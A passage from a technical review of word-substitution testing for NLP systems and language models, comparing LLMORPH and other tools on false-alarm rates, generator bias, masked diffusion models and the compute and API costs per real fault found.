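Some of the altered texts were useless. "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" became "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" Hyun and colleagues don't say which generator produced this, but "dead body" looks more like a substitution from a synonym dictionary than from a language model.

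To discount such texts, they multiplied the failure rate by an automatic quality score, which depends mainly on how similar the original and altered sentences are. The score is zero when the similarity is 0.98 or more, because the sentence is then treated as unchanged. But changing one word in a long sentence can leave the similarity above that level, as replacing "show" with "think" did in PatInv's tests, so good substitutions may score zero. Nobody checked by hand how many of the reported faults were real.

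### How LLMORPH makes its tests

Cho and colleagues did check. Their tool, LLMORPH, ran the roughly 560,000 tests mentioned in the background section. They collected 191 relations for 24 tasks, from translation to plagiarism detection, and their online list, *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, is open to additions. They implemented 36 of the relations for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

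The systems under test were GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral. For 15 of the relations, ordinary code made the changes, such as adding spaces. Hermes 2 made the changes for the other 21, including those that used synonyms, antonyms and paraphrases. Its prompts included the same few worked examples for every task. The paraphrasing prompt ended with "Only output the changed text, nothing else."

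On average, 18% of the tests reported a fault. The figure was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2. It varied much more between relations:

| Change to the input | Source of the change | Expected output | Tests reporting a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | code | same | 10% |
| paraphrase | Hermes 2 | same | 17% |
| synonyms | Hermes 2 | same | 19% |
| antonyms | Hermes 2 | different | 27% |
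| keywords removed | Hermes 2 | different | 39% |

The first row is a baseline in which the input stayed the same. One test in ten still reported a fault, because the system answered differently the second time or the program failed to recognise two equivalent answers. So a good part of the 19% for synonyms may not be caused by the synonyms. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the synonym tests for questions and sentence pairs altered one part of the input, then the other, then both, which gives those tasks more weight.

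### How many of the reported faults were real

Cho and colleagues read 967 of the reports (937 according to the paper's introduction) and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They picked three reports at random for each combination of system, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counts as much as one that often failed. The 62% is therefore an average over many kinds of test, and the share of real faults among all 99,099 reports could be higher or lower.

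This sampling also leaves little evidence about any single relation. With four tasks and three systems, at most 36 of the 967 reports came from synonym substitution. If the true false-alarm rate for synonyms were 38%, the overall average, chance could easily move the measured rate by 16 percentage points in either direction. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a later paper about the tool, gives false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Some of that spread is probably due to chance, since a relation that applies to only one task had at most nine reports.

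The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. The generator either changed the input too little when the output should differ or too much when the output should stay the same. For instance, the misspelling relation turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?"

Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. In question answering, different ways of saying "unknown" caused 31% of all false alarms. In the task of naming relations, 24% arose because a question had several right answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but the program treated the two answers as inconsistent.

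A third problem is that synonyms can differ in strength, which affects sentiment scores, as with "good" and "excellent" in the background section. LLMORPH treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1, but changing "great" to "superb" may correctly raise the score by more than that. A better generator could avoid "superb" if the prompt asked for a word of equal strength, but "superb" is a valid answer to a prompt that asks only for a synonym.

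### How much a perfect generator could help

Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times with the same inputs, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the reports they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty inputs recurred every time. Of the false alarms caused by the comparison, between 0% and 11% did, depending on the type. This is probably because a faulty input is still faulty on every run, while a system that worded its answer differently once may give a matching answer the next time.

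Rerunning tests is a poor way to remove false alarms. Only 21% of real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 23% of false alarms. Out of 100 reports, a tester who kept only those that recurred in every run would keep about 13 of the 62 real faults and 9 of the 38 false alarms. Precision would fall slightly, from 62% to about 60%.

The same figures limit how many false alarms can have come from faulty inputs. Let $s$ be their share of all false alarms. Since 46% of them recurred every time, they alone account for a share of $0.46s$ of false alarms that always recurred. The total was 0.23, so

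$$0.46s \le 0.23 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \le 0.5$$

Faulty inputs can account for at most half of the false alarms, 19 of 38. Without those inputs, the 100 reports would shrink to 62 real faults and at least 19 false alarms, so precision would be at most about 77%. Ordinary code produced some of the faulty inputs, so perfecting the language model alone would probably achieve less. The estimate is rough because it relies on rounded figures from a small sample, and it applies only to LLMORPH's mix of relations and its way of comparing outputs.

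### Do large language models make false alarms more common?

Cho and colleagues list the false-alarm rates from 15 earlier studies of language software, which range from 0% to 57%. They call their own results comparable, which is generous, since their average of 38% exceeds the highest rate in 11 of the 15 studies. They conclude that false alarms are unavoidable even when a large language model makes the changes.

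This doesn't show that Hermes 2 was a worse generator than those used in earlier tools. Those tools mostly tested a single task with relations designed for it. LLMORPH applied many of its relations to tasks they weren't designed for, and two of its four tasks have free-form answers that are hard to compare.

Terragni makes a slightly stronger claim, that large language models make the problem neither worse nor better. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't test a masked model making the same synonym changes, and Hermes 2 was the only large language model that altered inputs. Cho and colleagues chose Hermes 2 over GPT-4 for practical reasons and did only preliminary checks of how well it followed the prompts. They suggest repeating the experiment with a dedicated generator and with more advanced models.

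The models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024. Today's models are far stronger and should produce fewer faulty inputs, so the 62% does not show the best precision available now. The problems with "unknown" and with "son" and "successor" would remain with any generator until someone improved the comparison.

Terragni recommends a use that tolerates false alarms better. A team picks five to ten relations, runs them whenever it changes the system or its prompt, and watches whether the failure rate drifts, so nobody has to read every report. But the rate can still mislead if many tests are invalid. Suppose 90% of the tests are valid, and an update cuts the failure rate on them from 10% to 5%. If the updated system fails 60% of the invalid tests instead of 40%, the overall failure rate falls only from 13% to 10.5%.

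### Using one model as both generator and system under test

LLMORPH also uses the system under test as the generator unless the tester chooses another model. If the system wrongly treats two words as synonyms, it may replace one with the other and then process the new sentence with the same error. Its answer doesn't change, so the test passes without exposing either mistake.

In the main experiment, Hermes 2 both generated the tests and was one of the three systems tested, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced bias. It had the highest failure rate of the three, so its own tests were evidently not very easy for it. But it may also have been the weakest system, and it might have failed even more often on another model's tests.

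Hyun and colleagues tested every combination of generator and system. The table gives their effectiveness score, the failure rate multiplied by quality.

| System under test | Changes by code | Changes by PaLM | Changes by GPT-3.5 | Changes by Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 0.22 | **0.09** | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | **0.28** | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.30 | **0.12** |

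PaLM and Llama 2 each got their lowest score on their own changes (in bold). Llama 2's changes worked well enough on the other two systems, so weak changes alone can't explain its 0.12. GPT-3.5, by contrast, got its highest score on its own changes. The results are suggestive, but with only three models and an automatic quality score, they don't establish a rule.

Better evidence comes from translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote test passages in four languages with relatively little text online, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every passage into English, and a separate program ranked the translations from first to third. On average, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own passages than on the others'. When the models also judged the translations,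 this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to each model reverting to its own patterns of writing in a language it handles poorly. In extreme cases a model produces repetitive text, which it then translates better than the other models do. The effect is hard to measure in widely used languages because all three models translate them almost perfectly.

This bias probably affects a word-substitution test less, because a person wrote the seed sentence and the generator changes only a small part of it. Still, using a different model as the generator is an easy precaution.

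### Studies from 2026

Chen and Besenk kept the generator separate from the systems under test. The generator was a large language model running on their own machines, and the systems under test were much smaller classifiers. One prompt instructed the generator to remove an influential word or replace it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". The generator also had to indicate whether it had preserved the meaning and grammar.

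Another prompt told the generator to insert a misleading word while keeping the text coherent and fluent. In one of the paper's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The new sentence easily passes the automatic check on meaning, but most readers would say the opinion has changed. The instruction is at least partly responsible, since it is very hard to call something terrible without making a positive review less positive. A stronger model might write a smoother sentence that still changes the opinion.

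Generators can also change the meaning too little. *LIME-LLM* (2026), a method for explaining a classifier's decisions, uses a large language model to fill in hidden words so that the text gets a different label. The paper warns that models tend to favor fluency and replace "terrible" with "poor" instead of "great", so its prompt forbids synonyms. Tests like PatInv's would need a similar instruction, because "poor" and "terrible" can have the same translation.

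Some tools add a check after the generator. Zheng and colleagues describe one that uses a large language model to write questions, then checks for consistency to remove false alarms.

None of these studies measures how often today's leading models fail when asked directly for a synonym. The failure rate may well be low for everyday words, since the request is so clear. Contracts and prescriptions would be a harder test, because a near-synonym can change a legal obligation or the dose of a drug.

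### Masked diffusion models

A newer kind of model might combine the control of a masked model with the flexibility of a prompt. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain that a *masked diffusion model* starts with a row of masks, fills in a few of them, and repeats until none are left. Its training closely resembles BERT's. BERT's training program always picks 15% of the tokens for prediction, but here the share of hidden tokens, $t$, varies at random between 0 and 1. The loss averages BERT's loss over all these shares:

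$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}\right]$$

Dividing by $t$ stops heavily masked passages from dominating the total. Because the model is trained with any number of tokens masked, it can both write whole texts and fill a gap of several tokens using the words on either side. In an example from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), the model fills two masks before "is the 46th president of the United States" with "Joe Biden".

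A diffusion model would help testers replace words that the vocabulary splits into pieces. BERT-Attack had to rank up to 110,592 combinations for a three-piece word, while a diffusion model can fill in one piece and consider it when choosing the next. The tester would still have to decide how many masks to use.

A tester could also put the seed sentence and the request for a synonym in the prompt, then prefill the model's answer with a copy of the sentence in which only the target word is masked. The model would have access to the original word and the instruction, but could change only the masked word. No published word-substitution test seems to work this way yet.

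The choice of model would matter. Kuleshov and colleagues list open models with 3 billion to 100 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for the smaller version of BERT. LLaDA and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion use masks, but Google's Gemma Diffusion starts from random words, so it has no mask to put in the gap.

A diffusion model can also make errors when it fills several masks in the same step to save time. It chooses each token independently of the others, so it may produce "she sell" instead of "she sells" or "they sell". Filling one mask at a time avoids this and is practical for a gap of only two or three tokens.

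It is also possible to steer these models towards a property $y$, such as "has the same sentiment as the seed sentence", with a separate classifier that estimates how likely a text $x$ is to have it:

$$P_{\gamma}(x \mid y) \propto P(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,P(x)$$

The first factor favours text with the property, the second favours natural text, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Arefyev and colleagues combined two factors in much the same way to choose between "automobile" and "bike". The approach has the same weakness here, because it depends on the classifier to recognise when a new word changes the meaning. If $\gamma$ is too high, the text also becomes unnatural.

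Where the tester puts the gap may also matter. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, found that diffusion language models are usually poor at filling gaps in a prompt, because their instruction training masks only the responses. Masking both prompts and responses during that training solved the problem. With a diffusion model trained the usual way, the tester should therefore put the masked copy of the sentence in the response.

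## What the tests cost to run

Word-substitution testing involves four kinds of work: proposing the new words, filtering the sentences, running the system under test, and having people inspect the reported faults. The choice of generator directly affects how much work the first takes, and it also affects the last because bad substitutions cause false alarms that people must inspect.

### Counting model runs

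If a tester masks eight positions in a 20-token sentence and takes ten candidates for each, the result is 80 follow-up sentences. The generator runs only eight times, once for each position, but the other steps need many more runs.

| Step | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Propose words, with each position masked in turn | 8 |
| Propose words, with all words visible (as in BERT-Attack) | 1 |
| Compare whole-sentence vectors | 81 |
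| Score fluency with a left-to-right model | 80 |
| Score fluency with pseudo-perplexity | 1,600 |
| Run the system under test | 81 |

The two counts of 81 include the seed sentence. Pseudo-perplexity takes 1,600 runs because it masks each of the 20 tokens in each of the 80 sentences. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 scores all the tokens of a sentence in one run, so it can compute a similar score for the 80 sentences in 80 runs.

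The filter therefore needs 200 times as many runs as the generator, but it doesn't take 200 times as long, because a graphics card can process many inputs in one batch. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced the masked model ModernBERT, reports that an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, could hold a batch of 1,096 documents of up to 512 tokens each when running BERT. The 1,600 masked sentences total 32,000 tokens, about as many as 63 documents of 512 tokens, so they should fit in a single batch.

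### Where SIT spent its time

Pinjia He and colleagues timed SIT in 2019 on a workstation with a six-core processor and a GeForce GTX 1070 graphics card. Each of their two sets of 100 CNN sentences required an average of 2,012 translations. Testing Google Translate on one set took 1,488 seconds (about 25 minutes), including 1,417 seconds to get the translations. Getting translations from Bing took 870 seconds.

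The other steps took 71 seconds, of which parsing the translations took 19 and everything else, including BERT, took about 52. Even a generator that took no time would have cut the total time by at most 3.5%.

Google took about 0.7 seconds to translate each sentence. Much of that was probably waiting time, which a tester might reduce by sending several sentences at once. He and colleagues note that developers testing their own translator would finish much sooner. They cite a speed of about 20 sentences per second on one graphics card of the time, which would cut the translation time from 1,417 seconds to about 100. At 200 sentences per second, translation would take 10 seconds, and generating the sentences could become the slowest step.

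Inspecting the reports probably took longer than all the computing. SIT reported 92 seed sentences for Google across the two sets. If a bilingual reader needs two minutes for each report, reading them all would take about three hours, including 56 minutes on the 28 false alarms. The computing takes 50 minutes and can run overnight.

### Searches that query the system repeatedly

SIT translates each sentence once, which makes about 20 translations per seed sentence. A search runs, or *queries*, the system under test far more often. Li and colleagues measured the average number of queries per text for BERT-Attack and two older methods, using BERT classifiers as the systems under test.

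| Type of text | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news stories | 43 | 213 | 357 | 3,495 |
| Film reviews | 215 | 454 | 1,134 | 6,493 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 1,558 | 4,403 | 28,508 |

The genetic algorithm's figures for film reviews and long articles come from only 50 texts each. BERT-Attack uses one query per word to rank the words by importance, so a 215-word review needs about 215 queries, nearly half of the 454 queries, before the program tries any replacements.

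A search's running time depends on more than the number of queries. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per film review, TextFooler 42 seconds and the genetic algorithm 2,582 seconds, or 43 minutes. That is about 0.04 seconds per query for the first two methods and 0.4 seconds for the third. The genetic algorithm also uses a language model to score its attempts, which may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues avoided such scoring partly because it is slow.

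Jin and colleagues found that the number of queries TextFooler needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, at roughly two to eight queries per word. The number also depends on the classifier. On film reviews, TextFooler needed 524 queries against a simple neural network, 666 against a somewhat more accurate one, and 1,134 against BERT, which was the most accurate and the hardest to fool. Testing a better system tends to take more queries because the search moves on to more words when the first replacements fail.

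Better search methods can greatly reduce the number of queries. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) cut the genetic algorithm's average on film reviews from 6,493 queries to 212. The new version also fooled the classifier more often, though it changed slightly more words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who tried to fool a classifier by hand needed even fewer queries, an average of 10.9 for each success. But people's time is expensive, so using them would be worthwhile only if each query cost a great deal.

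### When cost decides the generator

Li and colleagues, who designed CLARE, chose a distilled version of RoBERTa as their main generator because it was fast. CLARE processed 0.14 news stories per second with the distilled model, 0.07 with the full RoBERTa and 0.06 with BERT. At those speeds, the 1,000 stories in their experiment would take about two hours, four hours and four and a half hours respectively.

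Changing only the generator in CLARE halved the total time, which suggests that RoBERTa had taken about half of it or more. In SIT, the generator took at most 3.5% of the time. The generator's share was larger in CLARE because the system under test was a fast classifier that didn't involve a remote service, and because CLARE fills masks at every position of every story. A tester should therefore time each step before switching to a faster generator.

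The distilled model fooled the classifier as often as the larger ones, so in this case the faster model had no visible drawback. CLARE used a distilled model for speed, and *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* then used the same kind because CLARE had.

For LLMORPH, Cho and colleagues changed the inputs with Hermes 2 instead of GPT-4 because of GPT-4's rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. They thought GPT-4 might make better changes, so the 62% share of real faults in their hand-checked sample may not reflect the best model available.

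The researchers made each altered input only once because repeating the experiments would have taken too much time and computing. For the same reason, they reran only the 99,099 tests that had failed, rather than all 561,267. The reruns therefore show how often a failure recurs, but not how often a test that passed would fail on another try.

### Current speeds

Newer masked models are no faster than BERT on short texts. The table gives the speeds that *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* reports for the RTX 4090, in thousands of tokens per second. The documents in the last column varied in length and averaged 256 tokens.

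| Model | Parameters | All documents 512 tokens | Mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 110 million | 180.4 | 90.2 |
| ModernBERT, smaller version | 149 million | 148.1 | 147.3 |
| DeBERTa-V3, smaller version | 183 million | 70.2 | 35.1 |
| BERT, larger version | 330 million | 54.4 | 27.2 |
| ModernBERT, larger version | 395 million | 52.3 | 52.9 |

BERT runs half as fast on documents of mixed lengths because the program pads the short ones to match the longest, and BERT processes the padding too. ModernBERT skips the padding. This difference matters less for word-substitution tests, because follow-up sentences made from the same seed sentence have nearly the same length and a tester can batch them together.

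Later measurements show the same order. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) measured 76,200 tokens per second for the smaller ModernBERT and about 98,000 for models with BERT's design, using an A100 data-centre card. *NeoBERT* (2025) also found BERT and RoBERTa the most efficient for texts of up to 512 tokens. The newer designs are faster mainly on long documents, which few word-substitution tests use.

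At ModernBERT's 148,100 tokens per second, the eight generator runs would take about a thousandth of a second and the 1,600 filter runs about 0.2 seconds. Real tests would be slower, because graphics cards work less efficiently on short texts. *Avey-B* (2026) reports that ModernBERT and two other models at first process more tokens per second as texts get longer, and the shortest texts it tested had 128 tokens.

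Such measurements may also leave out the final layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for each word. *TabiBERT* (2025), about a Turkish model with ModernBERT's design, notes that most applications discard this layer. A generator needs it, but only at the mask. With vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,176 entries, the layer takes about 38.5 million multiplications per token, roughly a third as many as the rest of the model. Running it only at the mask adds less than 2% to the work for a 20-token sentence.

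A left-to-right model takes only slightly longer to read text than a model that reads in both directions. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (November 2026) compared two models of about 500 million parameters on an A100. The bidirectional model processed 641 texts per second, each 128 tokens long, and the left-to-right model processed 537. Large language models take more computing time as generators mainly because they are far bigger and write their answers one token at a time.

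### Current prices

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable GPT-6.2 model, on November 17, 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the company lowered Astra's rates at the same time. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the standard price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Batch processing costs half as much, but the results take longer.

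Astra always reasons before it answers, so even a request for one synonym produces extra tokens. Suppose a request has 100 input tokens and the model produces 330 tokens, mostly reasoning, which OpenAI charges for as output. The request costs 1.4 cents:

$$\frac{100 \times \$8 + 330 \times \$40}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.014$$

Sending a separate request for each of the 80 follow-up sentences costs $1.12. The tester can instead ask for a list of ten replacements at each position and insert them with ordinary code, which takes eight requests and costs about 11 cents. Inserting the words with code also prevents the model from changing the rest of the sentence. A smaller model would cost less, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the cheaper Sol for everyday work.

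Prices matter more when the system under test is a commercial model. A 215-word film review with instructions might come to 300 tokens. At Astra's standard price, BERT-Attack's 454 queries would cost about $1.10 per review for the input alone, and the genetic algorithm's 6,493 would cost about $16.

### Cost per real fault

A tester can compare generators by dividing the total cost by the number of real faults found:

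$$\text{cost per real fault} = \frac{\text{generation} + \text{filtering} + \text{system runs} + \text{inspection}}{\text{real faults found}}$$

Let $m$ be the average computing cost of a test, covering the first three items, and $c$ the cost of inspecting one report. As in the precision formula, $v$ is the share of tests that are valid and $e$ is the rate at which valid tests expose a fault. Then

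$$\text{cost per real fault} = \frac{m}{ve} + \frac{c}{\text{precision}}$$

If precision is 25%, a person reads four reports for every real fault, so inspection costs $4c$ per fault. A better generator reduces both terms by raising $v$, but it also raises $m$ if it has a higher price.

The illustrative figures below are for 10,000 tests that have passed the filter. Valid tests expose a fault 2% of the time, and invalid tests raise an alarm 40% of the time. Inspecting a report takes two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. The masked model costs almost nothing to run, the large language model costs 1.4 cents per test, and filtering and system runs together cost $20.

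| Generator and filter | Valid share | Real faults | False alarms | Generation | Inspection | Cost per real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked model, weak filter | 80% | 160 | 800 | $0 | $960 | $6.13 |
| Large language model, weak filter | 95% | 190 | 200 | $140 | $390 | $2.89 |
| Masked model, strong filter | 95% | 190 | 200 | $0 | $390 | $2.16 |
| Large language model, strong filter | 96% | 192 | 160 | $140 | $352 | $2.67 |

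With the weak filter, a tester who uses the large language model spends $140 on generation, saves $570 on inspection and finds 30 more real faults. The model would still be worth using at up to about 7.5 cents per test.

With the strong filter, the large language model raises the valid share by only one percentage point, which doesn't justify the extra cost. It would break even at about 0.4 cents per test. Asking for ten replacements at once lowers the price to 0.14 cents, so the wording of the prompt can determine which generator is cheaper.

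Which model is cheaper also depends on who inspects the reports. If a doctor reads them at $5 each, the large language model is slightly cheaper even with the strong filter, at $10.00 per real fault compared with $10.37 for the masked model. If another language model inspects them for 2 cents each, the masked model is cheaper even with the weak filter, at about 25 cents per real fault compared with 88 cents. But these last figures assume that the inspecting model makes no mistakes.

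A good generator becomes more valuable as the system under test improves. If only 0.2% of valid tests expose a fault, precision falls, and the cost per real fault with the weak filter rises to about $52 for the masked model and $20 for the large language model.

Reusing tests also favours the more expensive generator. A team that saves its follow-up sentences and runs them on ten versions of a system pays for generation only once, so the $140 comes to $14 per version. The team still has to run the system and inspect new alarms each time. If each version has its own faults and alarms at the rates in the table, the large language model is then cheaper with either filter.
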